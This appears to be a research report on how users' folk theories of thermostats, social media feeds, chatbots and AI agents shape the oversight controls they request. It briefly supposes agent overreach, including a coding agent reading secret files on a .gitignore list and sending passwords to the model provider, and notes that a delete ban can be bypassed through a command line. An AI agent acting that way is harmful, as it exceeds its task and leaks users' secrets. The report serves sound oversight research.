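# How users' folk theories of AI agents shape the oversight they ask for

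## What folk theories and mental models are, and how they bear on oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It might send email, edit files or buy things on someone's behalf. Most people who use agents cannot see how they work inside, so they piece together an explanation from what they see the agents do and what other people tell them. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) call such an explanation a folk theory. Folk theories of technical systems are often wrong, but people act on them anyway. Users' theories of an agent can affect which of its actions they check and which controls and explanations they ask its makers to provide.

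Folk theories therefore matter for oversight, which means noticing when a system goes wrong and being able to stop or correct it in time. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett et al., 2026) describes oversight in nearly the same terms and notes that laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require it. Oversight takes more than understanding the system, but understanding is the part that folk theories affect most directly. A user with a wrong theory may ask for the wrong protection and feel safer once they have it.

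### Folk theories and mental models

The anthropologist Willett Kempton gave an early definition of folk theory in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), a study of thermostats. He called such theories "folk" because a social group shares them and its members learn them from everyday experience or from each other, and "theories" because they use abstractions, which cover many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behavior. He contrasted them with the institutionalized theories that specialists learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments. HCI researchers now use a looser definition. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, a 2018 interview study by DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, defines folk theories as "intuitive, informal theories" that individuals develop to explain what a technological system does and what follows from it. This definition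 doesn't mention a social group, although the researchers still count conversations with friends as a source.

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which the person uses to predict what the system will do. The term comes from cognitive psychology, and Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* set out how it applies to machines. Norman distinguishes four easily confused things: the target system, *t*; the conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, which engineers or teachers devise to be accurate, consistent and complete; the user's mental model, *M(t)*; and the researcher's account of the user's mental model, *C(M(t))*. If *t* is an agent, *C(t)* is roughly its technical documentation, *M(t)* is what a user has in mind when handing it a task, and *C(M(t))* is what a researcher writes down after interviewing that user. Any published finding about what users believe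 is a *C(M(t))*, so it can misdescribe the users' mental models, which can themselves be wrong about the agent.

Norman did not expect mental models to be accurate. He found that they are incomplete and unstable, that people have trouble "running" them to work out what a machine will do next, and that people mix up similar devices. He watched experienced users solve arithmetic problems on several kinds of hand-held calculator while thinking aloud. Only one kind needed clearing before each new problem, but people cleared all of them, and pressed the CLEAR button several times to be sure. One user called an extra press of the ENTER button "just a superstition, but it makes me feel more comfortable". Norman thought the excess pressing was sensible because it takes almost no effort, works on every calculator, and spares the user from remembering what each one needs. But users who are unsure what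 a control does may also avoid it when they need it. One person who had to clear the display in the middle of a problem balked, because they did not know whether CLEAR would wipe the stored numbers too.

The remark about comfort is an early example of what can be called felt control, which is how much control users say they have rather than how much their actions change the outcome. Extra presses of ENTER raise felt control whether or not they affect the machine.

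DeVito and colleagues treat mental models and folk theories as closely related. They describe a mental model as a kind of functional blueprint of how a user thinks a system works, and a folk theory as less formal and less mechanical, taking in guiding beliefs about the whole system. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a workshop at a 2027 conference, complain that HCI papers often use the two terms interchangeably, which blurs what a study is about. An older dispute concerns whether "theory" is too grand a word. Kempton reports Andrea diSessa's view that what looks like one coherent theory is often a set of separate intuitions that people apply to situations as they come up. Kempton saw more coherence than that in his interviews but conceded that the word may be too strong. DeVito and colleagues, drawing on later cognitive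 science, partly agree with diSessa. They say that folk theories are often fragmentary and that people can hold several at once without minding that they conflict.

If people hold fragments, an interviewer's question may determine which fragment they express, and a tidy list of "the theories users hold" will make those theories seem more settled than they are.

### What a system does and how it works

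Researchers also distinguish functional understanding, which is knowing what a system does and how to use it, from structural understanding, which is knowing how it works inside. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who thinks that a computer shows whatever the user types and remembers it once the user presses "save". This model is enough to predict that switching off without saving will lose the work, but it doesn't help when the computer fails to start. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) argues that structural understanding matters most when something goes wrong, because a purely functional model may lack the concepts a person needs to diagnose the fault. The evidence that oversight depends on structural understanding is weaker than one might expect, given that oversight is mostly about things going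 wrong.

A language-model agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself. It generates a request, such as a line that names a file to open, and ordinary software around the model reads the request and runs the matching tool. The software adds the result to the text that goes back into the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The agent's memory is largely stored text, such as notes from earlier sessions, which the software feeds back to the model when it seems relevant. The software also enforces the permission rules, which determine whether a requested tool runs.

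Users encounter permission rules in two main forms. A runtime approval is a decision to allow or deny one action when the agent proposes it. A standing rule is set in advance and allows, forbids or requires approval for every action of one kind. Both can guard against overreach, which is when an agent acts beyond the task the user gave it.

A user who wants to make sure that an agent deletes nothing could type "never delete my files" into the chat. This adds a sentence to the model's input, which probably makes a deletion less likely, but every tool still works as before. The user could instead set a standing rule that forbids the delete tool. The model may still generate a request to delete something, but the software will refuse to run it. Even this rule may fall short if the agent has another tool, such as a command line, that can delete the same files. Someone with only functional understanding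 would see the message and the rule as two ways of saying no, and the message is quicker to set up.

Agents also produce text about their own workings. A reasoning trace is the text of the intermediate steps a model produces before it answers or acts, which the user may see in full or in summary. A self-explanation is an AI system's account of why it did something. Both are generated text, like the rest of the model's output. A user who reads them as a record of the system's internal processes has a folk theory about explanations, in addition to any theory they have about the agent.

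Sanchez and colleagues give an example of a harmful structural mistake. Programmers often keep a file called .gitignore, which lists the files that the version-control program Git should leave out of its records. The listed files commonly contain passwords and access keys. A programmer might believe that a coding agent cannot read these files. If that belief is wrong, the agent may read them and send the secrets to the outside company that runs the model.

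### The thermostat

Kempton's study is still the clearest example of a wrong theory guiding how people use a control. He chose thermostats because nobody has to study them at school, yet many people adjust one more than once a day, so they must rely on some theory of how it works. He interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general, then interviewed 12 people in eight longer sessions about heat and thermostats. He compared these interviews with automatic records of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses.

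He found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat measures the room's temperature and turns the furnace on and off to keep the room near the chosen temperature. The furnace runs at one speed, so the setting affects only how long it stays on. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially right, and the valve theory wrong.

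The fullest account of the valve theory came from a well-educated man in his thirties whom Kempton calls Bill. Bill compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal, where pushing further makes the system put out more power. When he came into a cold house, he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of hot air fast and then turn it down, though he sometimes held back because he thought it sinful. He thought a person kept the temperature steady by hand, by finding the setting at which the heat coming in matched the heat leaking out.

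Other people thought about thermostats as Bill did. Two of the 12 people in the longer interviews held the valve theory in full, and at least three more held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of the residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them just before. From this limited evidence, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The estimate is rough, and the variation among the students suggests that a preceding question about a tap or an oven can bring a different theory to mind.

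Kempton did not ask anyone how they would redesign the thermostat, but Bill's theory suggests what he would request. He wants the house to warm up faster and thinks the dial works like a gas pedal, so he would probably ask for a dial that goes higher or has a "maximum heat" position. Suppose the house is at 58°F and the furnace warms it by 5°F an hour. With the dial at 68, the furnace runs for two hours and stops. With the dial at 85, the house still takes two hours to reach 68, and the furnace then runs for more than three more hours unless somebody turns the dial down. A dial that went up to 100 would not get the house to 68 any sooner. A more powerful furnace would help, as would a timer that started the furnace before Bill came home, but his theory gives him no particular reason to think of either.

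Kempton claims that the valve theory serves its holders about as well as the correct feedback theory. Under the valve theory, you should turn the heat up when it gets colder outside, whereas under the feedback theory you shouldn't need to, because the thermostat holds the temperature by itself. In many houses turning it up works better, because cold air leaks in and the outlying rooms get chilly even when the thermostat reads the same. Overshooting can also make someone who has just come in from the cold comfortable sooner, because their clothes and the walls are still cold after the air reaches the right temperature. Kempton had no measurements of how large this effect is.

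The habit that most affects fuel use is turning the heat down at night. The valve theory supports this habit because it holds that a lower setting burns less fuel. That explanation is wrong, since the saving comes from a cooler house losing less heat through its walls, but it still leads people to do the right thing. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who held the feedback theory, refused to believe that turning the heat down saved fuel. He argued that after a night at 55°F, the furnace would burn more fuel getting everything back up to 65°F than if they had left the setting alone. He understood how the thermostat worked but lacked a theory of heat loss.

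Kulesza and colleagues, in the 2013 paper, call an explanation sound to the extent that everything in it is true, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. The husband's theory was sound but incomplete, and it led him to a worse decision than his wife's unsound one. Kempton concluded that converting everyone to the feedback theory would spare them some fiddling with the dial and the occasional night with the heat left on high by mistake, but could take away many people's reason for turning the heat down at night, which he thought would be a far larger loss. He roughly estimated that changes in thermostat use of all kinds were saving American households $5 billion a year.

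Trying to convert people to the feedback theory might not have worked anyway. When Kempton questioned him, Bill came up with a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off by itself at night, and decided that theirs must be a more sophisticated model. Seven months later he said he had forgotten the idea and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. Three people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a husband or wife out of turning up the dial for faster heat. Kempton suggested that they were trying to correct one belief when they needed to replace a whole theory that already worked well enough. But he also reports from related work that people who could see the heating system operate chose the feedback theory on their own.

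The study is weakest on the link between theory and behavior. In one of the New Jersey houses, somebody changed the thermostat almost every waking hour, as someone balancing heat by hand would. But Kempton could not interview that household, and he admits that the occupants may have been fighting over the temperature. Later, in a thesis on home heating, Revell looked for people who treat the control as a timer or a plain switch, as well as for valve and feedback theorists. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used a year of records from smart radiator valves in 47 flats and found that residents in about a quarter of the households hardly touched the controls. Such records show what people did with the dial, but not whether someone left it alone because they trusted it, misunderstood it or were warm enough.

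### Concern, theory and remedy

Bill's imagined request has three parts: a concern (the house is cold and he wants it warm soon), a theory (the dial controls the flow of heat) and a remedy (a dial that goes higher). The concern is sound, but the theory is wrong. A designer who built that dial would be accepting the theory without checking it, and one who rejected the request because of the theory would be ignoring the concern too. The useful response is to look for a remedy that addresses the concern and fits how the furnace works.

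The .gitignore case also divides into a concern, a theory and a remedy. The programmer's concern, a reasonable one, is that secrets might leave the machine. The theory is that an agent treats files on Git's ignore list as off limits, so the remedy is to add the secret files to that list. To protect them, the programmer would need to keep the secrets somewhere the agent cannot reach, or set a permission rule that the surrounding software enforces on every tool that can read files.

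A wrong theory can still lead to a useful or harmless remedy, so researchers can't count false beliefs to find out how many people are unprotected. Turning the thermostat down at night works whatever the reason behind it, and pressing CLEAR three times on a calculator does no harm. The husband had the better theory of the device but the worse plan. Researchers therefore have to test on the system itself whether a remedy protects anyone, separately from whether the belief behind it is true.

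Wrong theories may do more damage with agents than with thermostats because users are less likely to notice when they fail, though this is an argument and not a finding. DeVito and colleagues describe a folk theory as "good enough" when it helps its holder reach a goal, and they cite evidence that people revise a theory when it stops being useful. To do that, they have to notice that it has stopped being useful. Someone in a cold house knows within the hour that the plan has failed, but the programmer whose keys went to an outside company may never find out, and in the meantime the theory appears to be working. Norman lists observability among the properties a mental model needs, meaning that the parts of the model a person can access should match the parts of the system the person can see. When an agent works through files and websites in the background, its user sees little of the system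 to match with the model.

People may also keep their theories to themselves. Bill had a complete account of the thermostat, with operating rules and comparisons to other devices, but he called himself "ignorant" about how it worked. Kempton saw the same embarrassment in people who came to hear him talk about the study. A designer who asks users whether they understand an agent may hear "not really" and conclude that they have no theory, even though they use one daily.

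### Five questions

To get from a folk theory to a claim about oversight, a researcher needs answers to five questions:

1. What do users believe about the system?
2. Does the belief change what they ask for?
3. Does what they ask for protect them?
4. Does explanation correct the belief?
5. Does a corrected belief improve oversight?

The five questions call for different methods. Interviews and surveys can answer the first. The second requires linking a particular belief to a particular request, ideally by changing the belief and seeing whether the request changes too. The third can be answered by putting the control in place and counting what gets past it. The last two need experiments, and the fifth also needs a system that goes wrong while people are watching, so that they have something to oversee.

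Kempton discussed all five but had real data only on the first. He inferred what people would do from what they told him, judged the results by reasoning about physics, and relied on anecdotes about failed attempts at correction. He said that more needed to be known before anyone applied the work.

Recent research on AI is larger and more careful, but divided by goal. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that had drawn out people's mental models of AI systems. They found that some studies evaluate how well people understand one particular system, while others probe lay theories about a whole class of systems. Roughly, the studies of lay theories bear on the first question, and the evaluations bear on the fourth and sometimes the fifth. The second and third questions, about what people ask for and whether it works, do not fit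 well in either group. The review also found that the distinction between functional and structural understanding no longer covers everything researchers look for, since people also understand AI by analogy and by treating it as something like a person.

Even studies of the same question are hard to combine. Sanchez and colleagues' workshop proposal lists the methods in use: interviews, thinking aloud, having participants teach the system back to the researcher, comprehension scales, prediction tests, drawing, and card sorting. Each method rests on a different assumption about what a mental model is. A person could do well on a prediction test and draw a very inaccurate diagram, and it is not obvious which result should count as the mental model.

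Other work covers parts of the chain. On the first question, Cena and Grasso (2025) systematically review research on chatbots and voice assistants in *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, and trace users' frustration to a gap between what they expect and what they get. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports experiments on how people react to an AI they see as autonomous or sentient, which is close to the second question, although a reaction is not yet a request for a control. Rismani and colleagues address the fourth and fifth questions together, and their results suggest that understanding a system does not necessarily lead to better oversight. People who learned how a writing assistant works understood it better but still handed in letters with more errors, which may be a sign of overtrust, or relying on a system more than its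 performance warrants.

No study appears to cover all five questions by recording what users believe about an agent and what control they request, then testing that control, correcting the belief and measuring whether the same users catch more of the agent's mistakes. This report therefore has to combine studies of different people and systems, some of them much simpler than an agent.

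## Interview and laboratory studies of social media feeds

HCI researchers first developed methods for studying folk theories of algorithms in research on social media feeds. A feed is the list of posts people see when they open a site such as Facebook. A program, usually called "the algorithm", selects and orders these posts from everything a user's friends have shared. Users can't see how it works, as is often the case with agents, so they have to guess its rules from what it shows them.

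At first many users had no theory of the algorithm because they did not know it existed. *A path to understanding the effects of algorithm awareness* (Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues, 2014) described an informal survey in which almost nobody knew that Facebook filtered the feed, and a professor of medicine asked, "Why in the world would they do that?"

### Showing users what the feed had hidden

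A year later, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues recruited 40 Facebook users around Champaign, Illinois, for *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*. The sample roughly matched the US population on gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. They asked each person to imagine that a friend had posted a public story and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered their feed. When these people missed a story, they thought they had scrolled past it or hadn't visited often enough.

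The researchers then showed participants their own feeds in a tool called FeedVis. One column held every story that their friends had posted over up to a week, and a second held only the stories that Facebook had shown them. Another view sorted friends by how many of their posts had appeared in the participant's feed. Eleven of the unaware participants found that they had misjudged people. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and a few thought that a friend had left Facebook. The participant quoted in the paper's title had taken a friend's silence as a sign that the two weren't close. Because these users believed that the feed showed everything, they blamed themselves or their friends when posts were missing.

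The 15 people who already knew about the filter were more active users, opening Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about it, apparently because Facebook showed them how many people each post reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues concluded that users have to engage actively with the algorithm to discover it, because seeing its output is not enough. This is plausible, but awareness could also have caused some of the activity they measured. All the aware participants had adjusted their feed settings, for example, and people who know about a filter have more reason to look for its settings.

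Many participants were angry at first, and one compared the discovery to waking up in *The Matrix*. When asked to sort friends by how often they should appear, participants moved an average of 43% to a different category. But when they went through a sample of actual stories, they switched only 17% between "shown" and "hidden". Much of the hidden material consisted of posts such as birthday greetings between other people, and 21 of the 40 participants came to appreciate the filter. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since there were three categories for friends and two for stories. Still, these users would have asked a designer for a very different feed if questioned about friends, but only for modest repairs if questioned about stories.

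Two to six months later the researchers emailed everyone, and 30 people replied. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied, some of whom said they now worried about what they were missing. One participant had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. Twenty-one of the 30 said they now tried to influence what they saw. Thirteen had used the feed settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date, and ten had changed how they interacted with friends, for example by being choosier about clicking "like".

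Eslami and colleagues also report that awareness strengthened people's feeling of control. This is the weakest of the follow-up results, because the email asked about satisfaction and habits but not about control, there was no comparison group, and one respondent felt "less empowered" because Facebook could change the rules at any time. No one ran FeedVis again to see whether the new habits had changed the feeds. Sorting by date probably did what people wanted, but those who rationed their likes were guessing at the effect. They could have felt just as much more in control if they had guessed wrong. Later researchers tested this possibility with control settings that do nothing.

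### Ten theories, two of them usable

The 2015 paper left its participants' theories for later work. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) described ten theories, drawn from interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw alternative displays of their feeds. These were probably the same 40 people as in the 2015 paper, so the two papers should not count as independent samples. The list below follows Quartz's article *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”*.

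| Theory | What decides whether a post appears |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | How much the user interacts with the person who posted it |
| Global popularity | How many people like it or comment on it |
| Format | Whether it is text, a photo or a video |
| Narcissus | How much the person who posted it has in common with the user |
| Original content | Whether the person made it or passed on someone else's |
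| Control panel | What the user has hidden or set in the past |
| Loud and quiet friends | How often the person posts |
| Fresh blood | How recently the person became a friend |
| Randomness | Chance |
| Eye of Providence | An all-seeing Facebook, whose methods nobody can know |

Several of these theories can be true at once, and some people combined them cleverly. The user quoted in the paper's title held the personal engagement theory, and so "liked" a friend's post and then hid it, because liking the post did not mean wanting to hear about its subject all the time.

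Participants formed theories quickly once they had what the researchers call seams, which are visible hints of how an automated system works. Designers usually try to hide these hints so that users don't have to think about how a product works. FeedVis instead showed users where Facebook had dropped a story but not why, and they supplied the reason themselves. A seam like this can correct the belief that there is no filter, but people may still invent a wrong explanation of how the filter chooses stories. Participants made plans based on their theories, so people are likely to act on a wrong explanation too.

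When the researchers asked participants how they would get control of their feeds, people used only the personal engagement and control panel theories, as Quartz reports. Eight of the 40 could think of no way to change anything. Karahalios said in a 2017 talk that these two theories were useful because they gave people something to do, according to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017), live notes whose author warns that they are unreliable. Someone who thinks that the feed is random has nothing to adjust. Bill, the man who treated his thermostat as a gas pedal, likewise had no reason under his theory to think of a timer. One Facebook user, asked how to make a cousin's story appear, wanted instructions, not a new control: "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

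In her dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems*, Eslamimehdiabadi (2019) gave people different amounts of information about how an algorithm filtered online reviews. More information helped them understand the algorithm's decisions but did not change whether they agreed with them. If that holds more widely, correcting a user's theory won't necessarily change what the user asks for. The effect may depend on whether the request came from the theory or from the concern behind it.

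### A protest against a rumor

The best early evidence linking users' beliefs to their demands comes from a protest over a reported change to Twitter's feed. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its timeline, which showed the newest posts first, with one that an algorithm would rank by relevance. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. The report was false, and Twitter went on to add only some small features that promoted relevant tweets. For *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the protest. They and their assistants classified 10,050 by hand, of which only 77 were positive, and then trained software to classify the rest.

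The researchers explain the anger as expectation violation. People treat how a technology works now as a promise about how it will work, and they resist changes that seem to break it. Some tweets named specific losses, such as live sports updates or the ability to follow an event minute by minute. One imagined Twitter putting cat pictures ahead of news of an earthquake. Tweets this explicit made up 13% of the reactions in the hand-classified set. Another 31% expressed anger without details, which the researchers read as an objection to any change at all.

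About 23% of the hand-classified tweets contained some theory of the algorithm. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz sorted these theories into two kinds. Roughly 70% were abstract, meaning that users described the algorithm as an outside force that would change the timeline, perhaps making it like Facebook's, without saying how. The rest were operational, meaning that users named a criterion by which the algorithm would choose tweets, such as popularity, relevance to the user or Twitter's own interests.

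More detailed theories tended to go with more specific reactions. Tweets that mentioned a particular loss contained each kind of operational theory more often than chance would predict, and the vaguest angry tweets usually contained the vaguest theory. But even among the tweets that mentioned a loss, the most common theory was an abstract one, that the algorithm would be the opposite of a chronological timeline.

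The link may be somewhat weaker than it appears because the researchers read both the theory and the reaction from the same short tweet, so the two classifications partly measure the same words. Among the hand-classified tweets that called the change a cash grab and contained a theory, 69% expressed the theory that the algorithm would serve Twitter's own interests, which nearly restates the complaint. But the overlap is partial. Among those that accused Twitter of copying another platform, only 36% expressed the theory that the algorithm would work like that platform's. The researchers also say they have not shown causation. People might first decide what they value about Twitter and then build a theory that explains the threat to it.

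People's reactions in the tweets were also not always requests. Some tweets asked for things, such as an edit button or the option to go back to chronological order, but the researchers did not count which controls people wanted. They found that people who can say how a system might work tend to make complaints that a designer could act on. That doesn't mean the designer should act on them, and in this case the complaints were about a rumor.

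The tweets also contained much simpler theories than Facebook users had given in the laboratory. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz suggest that the two methods may capture different things. An interviewer's questions make people reason about causes on the spot, whereas a tweet may reveal a theory they already hold. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, instead asked 3,375 people for metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter. This reached far more people than interviews could, but revealed less about how each person reasoned. For oversight, the theories people already hold probably matter more, because no interviewer will be there to prompt further reasoning when an agent asks for permission to do something.

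### Where theories come from and how people revise them

In a 2018 interview study, DeVito, Birnholtz and three colleagues looked at how folk theories form. The 28 participants, aged 19 to 25, were mostly students. An interviewer put each factor a participant had mentioned on a card, and the participant arranged the cards to show how they thought Facebook, Twitter or Instagram chose an audience for their posts.

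Nearly all of them (89%) had drawn on the platform itself, by noticing patterns in their feeds or watching what happened after they did something. Half combined this with outside sources such as friends and news articles. One user had noticed a button for seeing less content of a certain kind, and inferred that the content of posts must affect what the algorithm shows. Adding a control can therefore shape users' theories of the algorithm, even if the control doesn't do what its label suggests.

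DeVito and colleagues judged 61% of the participants' theories to be malleable. One participant stated a theory as fact, called it a guess when the interviewer pressed, and rebuilt it when given cards with extra factors. Another 29% held rigid theories and mostly relied on their own observations of the platform. The researchers took the large malleable group as a sign that theories can be updated. But the test was gentle, because interviewers handed out the cards and watched whether people used them, and some people will use a card because someone has given it to them. The test also didn't show whether the revised theories were more accurate or lasted beyond the interview.

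At the end of each interview, participants arranged the cards again to show the algorithm they would prefer. The results would have shown each person's theory alongside the algorithm they wanted, but the paper does not report them.

DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed the folk theories of 25 LGBTQ+ people in the US for seven weeks in 2019. A post that reaches the wrong relatives can seriously harm people in this group. Participants completed tasks such as drawing how a post reaches its audience, listing the changes they had noticed and writing to a chief executive. All of them knew that algorithms were at work. The contrast with the 62.5% figure from 2015 probably reflects both the passage of time and this group's greater reason to pay attention.

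DeVito divides them into functional theorists, who think about what the algorithm does, and structural theorists, who think about how it decides. In a drawing, one functional theorist attributed the delivery of posts to "internet magic", while one structural theorist wrote out if-then rules. The labels resemble functional and structural understanding, but they describe how people theorize, not whether they are right, so a structural theorist can have an elaborate but mistaken account of how the algorithm works.

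People had to notice a change before they could revise a theory. Everyone noticed changes to visible features, and all but three noticed some change in what the algorithm did, but they attributed only about a third of these algorithmic changes to an algorithm. Their response depended largely on platform spirit, DeVito's term for the user's sense of what the platform is for. People mostly tried to adapt to changes that fit the platform's spirit. When a change violated it, most used the platform less or left, though some structural theorists stayed and resisted. One, who objected to Facebook choosing which friends to show, searched for neglected friends and liked many of their old posts to disrupt the ranking.

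Functional theorists who adapted usually waited, watched and adjusted familiar features such as privacy settings. Structural theorists experimented more. One recruited nine friends to test whether Facebook treated its "love" reaction differently from "like". Three of the ten used only "like", three used only "love", three reacted naturally and one did not react at all. They charted how often posts from chosen friends, pages and groups appeared, and concluded that "love" brought more posts from the same sources than "like" did. With three people in each main group, each with a different history on Facebook, the difference could easily have been due to chance, though the test was still far more careful than most users will ever make.

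The two groups also asked for different kinds of information. Functional theorists wanted simple language and no "large wall of text". Structural theorists were comfortable with detail but wanted it to be searchable. They also wanted to know why the platform had made a change. This is stronger evidence of a link between theory and demand than the Twitter protest, because DeVito asked people directly what would help. But the sample is small, and education or interest in technology could explain both how people theorize and what they like to read.

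In more recent work, *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) examined users' beliefs and the controls they wanted in the same session. The researchers held design workshops with 21 social media users who had depression, anxiety or PTSD. Participants first discussed how feeds affected their well-being, then built prototypes of an ideal platform from craft supplies or on a shared screen. In their theories, they described a disconnect between what they did, what the feed showed them and how it made them feel. Their prototypes let them tell the system what they had meant by an interaction, limit their consumption and give the feed explicit instructions. These requests fit the beliefs well, but some of the fit comes from the procedure, because the researchers had asked participants to build on the first discussion. The study could not show whether the controls would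 have protected anyone, because the prototypes were only drawings and models.

### Which theories were wrong?

Researchers can say with confidence that the 25 participants in the 2015 study who did not know their feed was filtered were wrong, because FeedVis showed the missing stories. They can seldom judge theories about how the algorithm chooses stories with the same confidence. Facebook keeps its method secret, and Eslami and colleagues cite a press estimate that the feed weighed close to 100,000 factors. With that many factors, theories based on personal engagement, popularity and format could all be partly right for some posts at some times. When participants in the 2018 study asked whether their ideas were accurate, the interviewers said they did not know. DeVito deliberately did not distinguish real changes from imagined ones, because people react to what they perceive.

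That choice is reasonable for studying why users behave as they do, but it means these studies mostly answer the first of the five questions, what users believe, and only partly answer the second, whether those beliefs change what users ask for. They can't establish how many requests rest on mistakes, and users can't tell whether their own requests do. *Investigating Users’ Understanding of Invisible Algorithms and Designing around It* (Eslami and Karahalios, 2017) points out that people who cannot check their beliefs about an algorithm cannot be sure what their actions will achieve.

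Occasionally the actual cause of what users see is known. Eslami and colleagues cite research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures appeared so often because other users liked them, which made the algorithm spread them. The users had a real concern, but they blamed the mothers for the algorithm's choice, and blocking them also cut off everything else they posted.

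Researchers could also have tested remedies without knowing the algorithm, by asking half of a group to change how they used "like" and then comparing everyone's feeds in FeedVis. The 2015 follow-up relied on participants' own reports instead, so whether their new tactics worked is unknown.

### From feeds to agents

People explain the effects of a hidden filter by something they can see, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to agents. If an agent that manages email files a message out of sight, its user may conclude that the sender never wrote. A log of everything the agent read and did would be what the Facebook studies call a seam. Those studies suggest that users would quickly form theories from the log, and that it would need to show enough to disprove some of the wrong ones. Users will probably form theories from controls too. A user who sees a switch labeled "ask before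 deleting" may infer that the agent can't delete anything without asking.

Expectation violation should matter at least as much with agents as with feeds, because people who give an agent a task have a clearer idea of what should happen than people who open a feed. But they can only object to violations they notice, and if an agent oversteps in the middle of a long task, the finished work may not show it.

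Other findings may not apply as well to agents, because agents take actions on a user's behalf. Feed users could experiment with little risk, since the worst result of a misplaced "like" was a few unwanted posts. Someone who tests a theory about an agent's limits on a real inbox may cause it to send an email. Cautious users might therefore test less and keep wrong theories longer, unless they have a copy to practice on.

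Users can also ask an agent why it did something and get a fluent answer, which may be wrong. The people in these studies got no explanations from Facebook's feed and had to rely on observation, friends and the news. With agents, vague theories like "internet magic" may therefore become rarer, while detailed wrong ones become more common. If detail makes requests more specific, as the Twitter study suggests, designers could receive precise requests for controls that address the wrong mechanism. The feed studies can't show how often this happens, so theories about chatbots need to be studied separately.

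Agents are easier to study than feeds in one respect, because much of what matters for oversight is in the ordinary software around the model, where researchers can test a belief directly. For example, they can test whether a coding agent reads files on Git's ignore list by putting a fake password in such a file and giving the agent a reason to look for it. They could then ask users what they expected to happen and count how many were wrong.

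## Interviews and usability tests with users of chatbots and agents

People who use chatbots and agents have more information for forming a theory of how the system works than people who scroll through a feed. They can question the system, compare its behavior with a person's, and draw on terms like "machine learning" that they have heard for years. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams interviewed small groups of users about how they thought these systems worked, and some teams also watched them use one.

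### How people build a theory of a chatbot

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analyzes focus groups in which laypeople discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of the chatbot, and comparing it to familiar objects. The theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like and what people can expect of it, and they shaped how people used it.

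Technical terms can mislead people who take them literally. "Machine learning" sounds as if the machine learns from everyone who talks to it. In most chatbots the underlying model doesn't change between conversations, although the company may later use conversations to train a new one. Someone who reasons from the term may worry that the chatbot will repeat their secrets to the next user, a worry that comes up in interviews about memory.

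Users' comparisons of chatbots to people are harder to interpret. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by a research center on news and technology, found that people in the US and India lacked clear words for how chatbots process information, so they used human ones like "thinking". A person who says a chatbot "read" a file may believe that it reads as people do, or may have no better verb. Interviewers have to ask follow-up questions to find out which.

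Failures also change people's theories. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students and described a recurring cycle during which a user's mental model develops. The user notices a failure, adopts a precaution such as checking the output, and finds a reason to keep using the tool until the next failure.

### Where users think their data goes

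In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that pass part of a task to another service, as agents do. Twenty-one people in the US, aged 18 to 62, went through the steps of booking a New York hotel twice, once with Google's Gemini, which used Google Hotels, and once with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which used the travel site Expedia. Participants stopped just before submitting each booking, then drew where their data had gone and explained the drawing aloud. Their drawings of Gemini fell into four groups.

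| Mental model | How participants thought the booking worked | People who held it for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Key player | The chatbot does the booking and exchanges data with Google, but is not as trustworthy as Google | 4 |
| Medium | The chatbot is a window through which details reach Google, which does the booking | 4 |
| Representation | The chatbot and Google are the same thing | 4 |
| Agent | The chatbot is a go-between that sends details straight to Google Hotels | 9 |

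All 21 people held the Agent model for ChatGPT. They thought the chatbot passed their details to Expedia, and they left OpenAI out of the path those details took.

The company that runs a chatbot receives whatever the user types, and its software passes the language model's requests on to the travel service. Wang and colleagues judged all four mental models incomplete or inaccurate because several organizations may hold the data along the way. The Agent model has the most serious gap, since it omits the company that runs the chatbot, the only one certain to receive the whole conversation.

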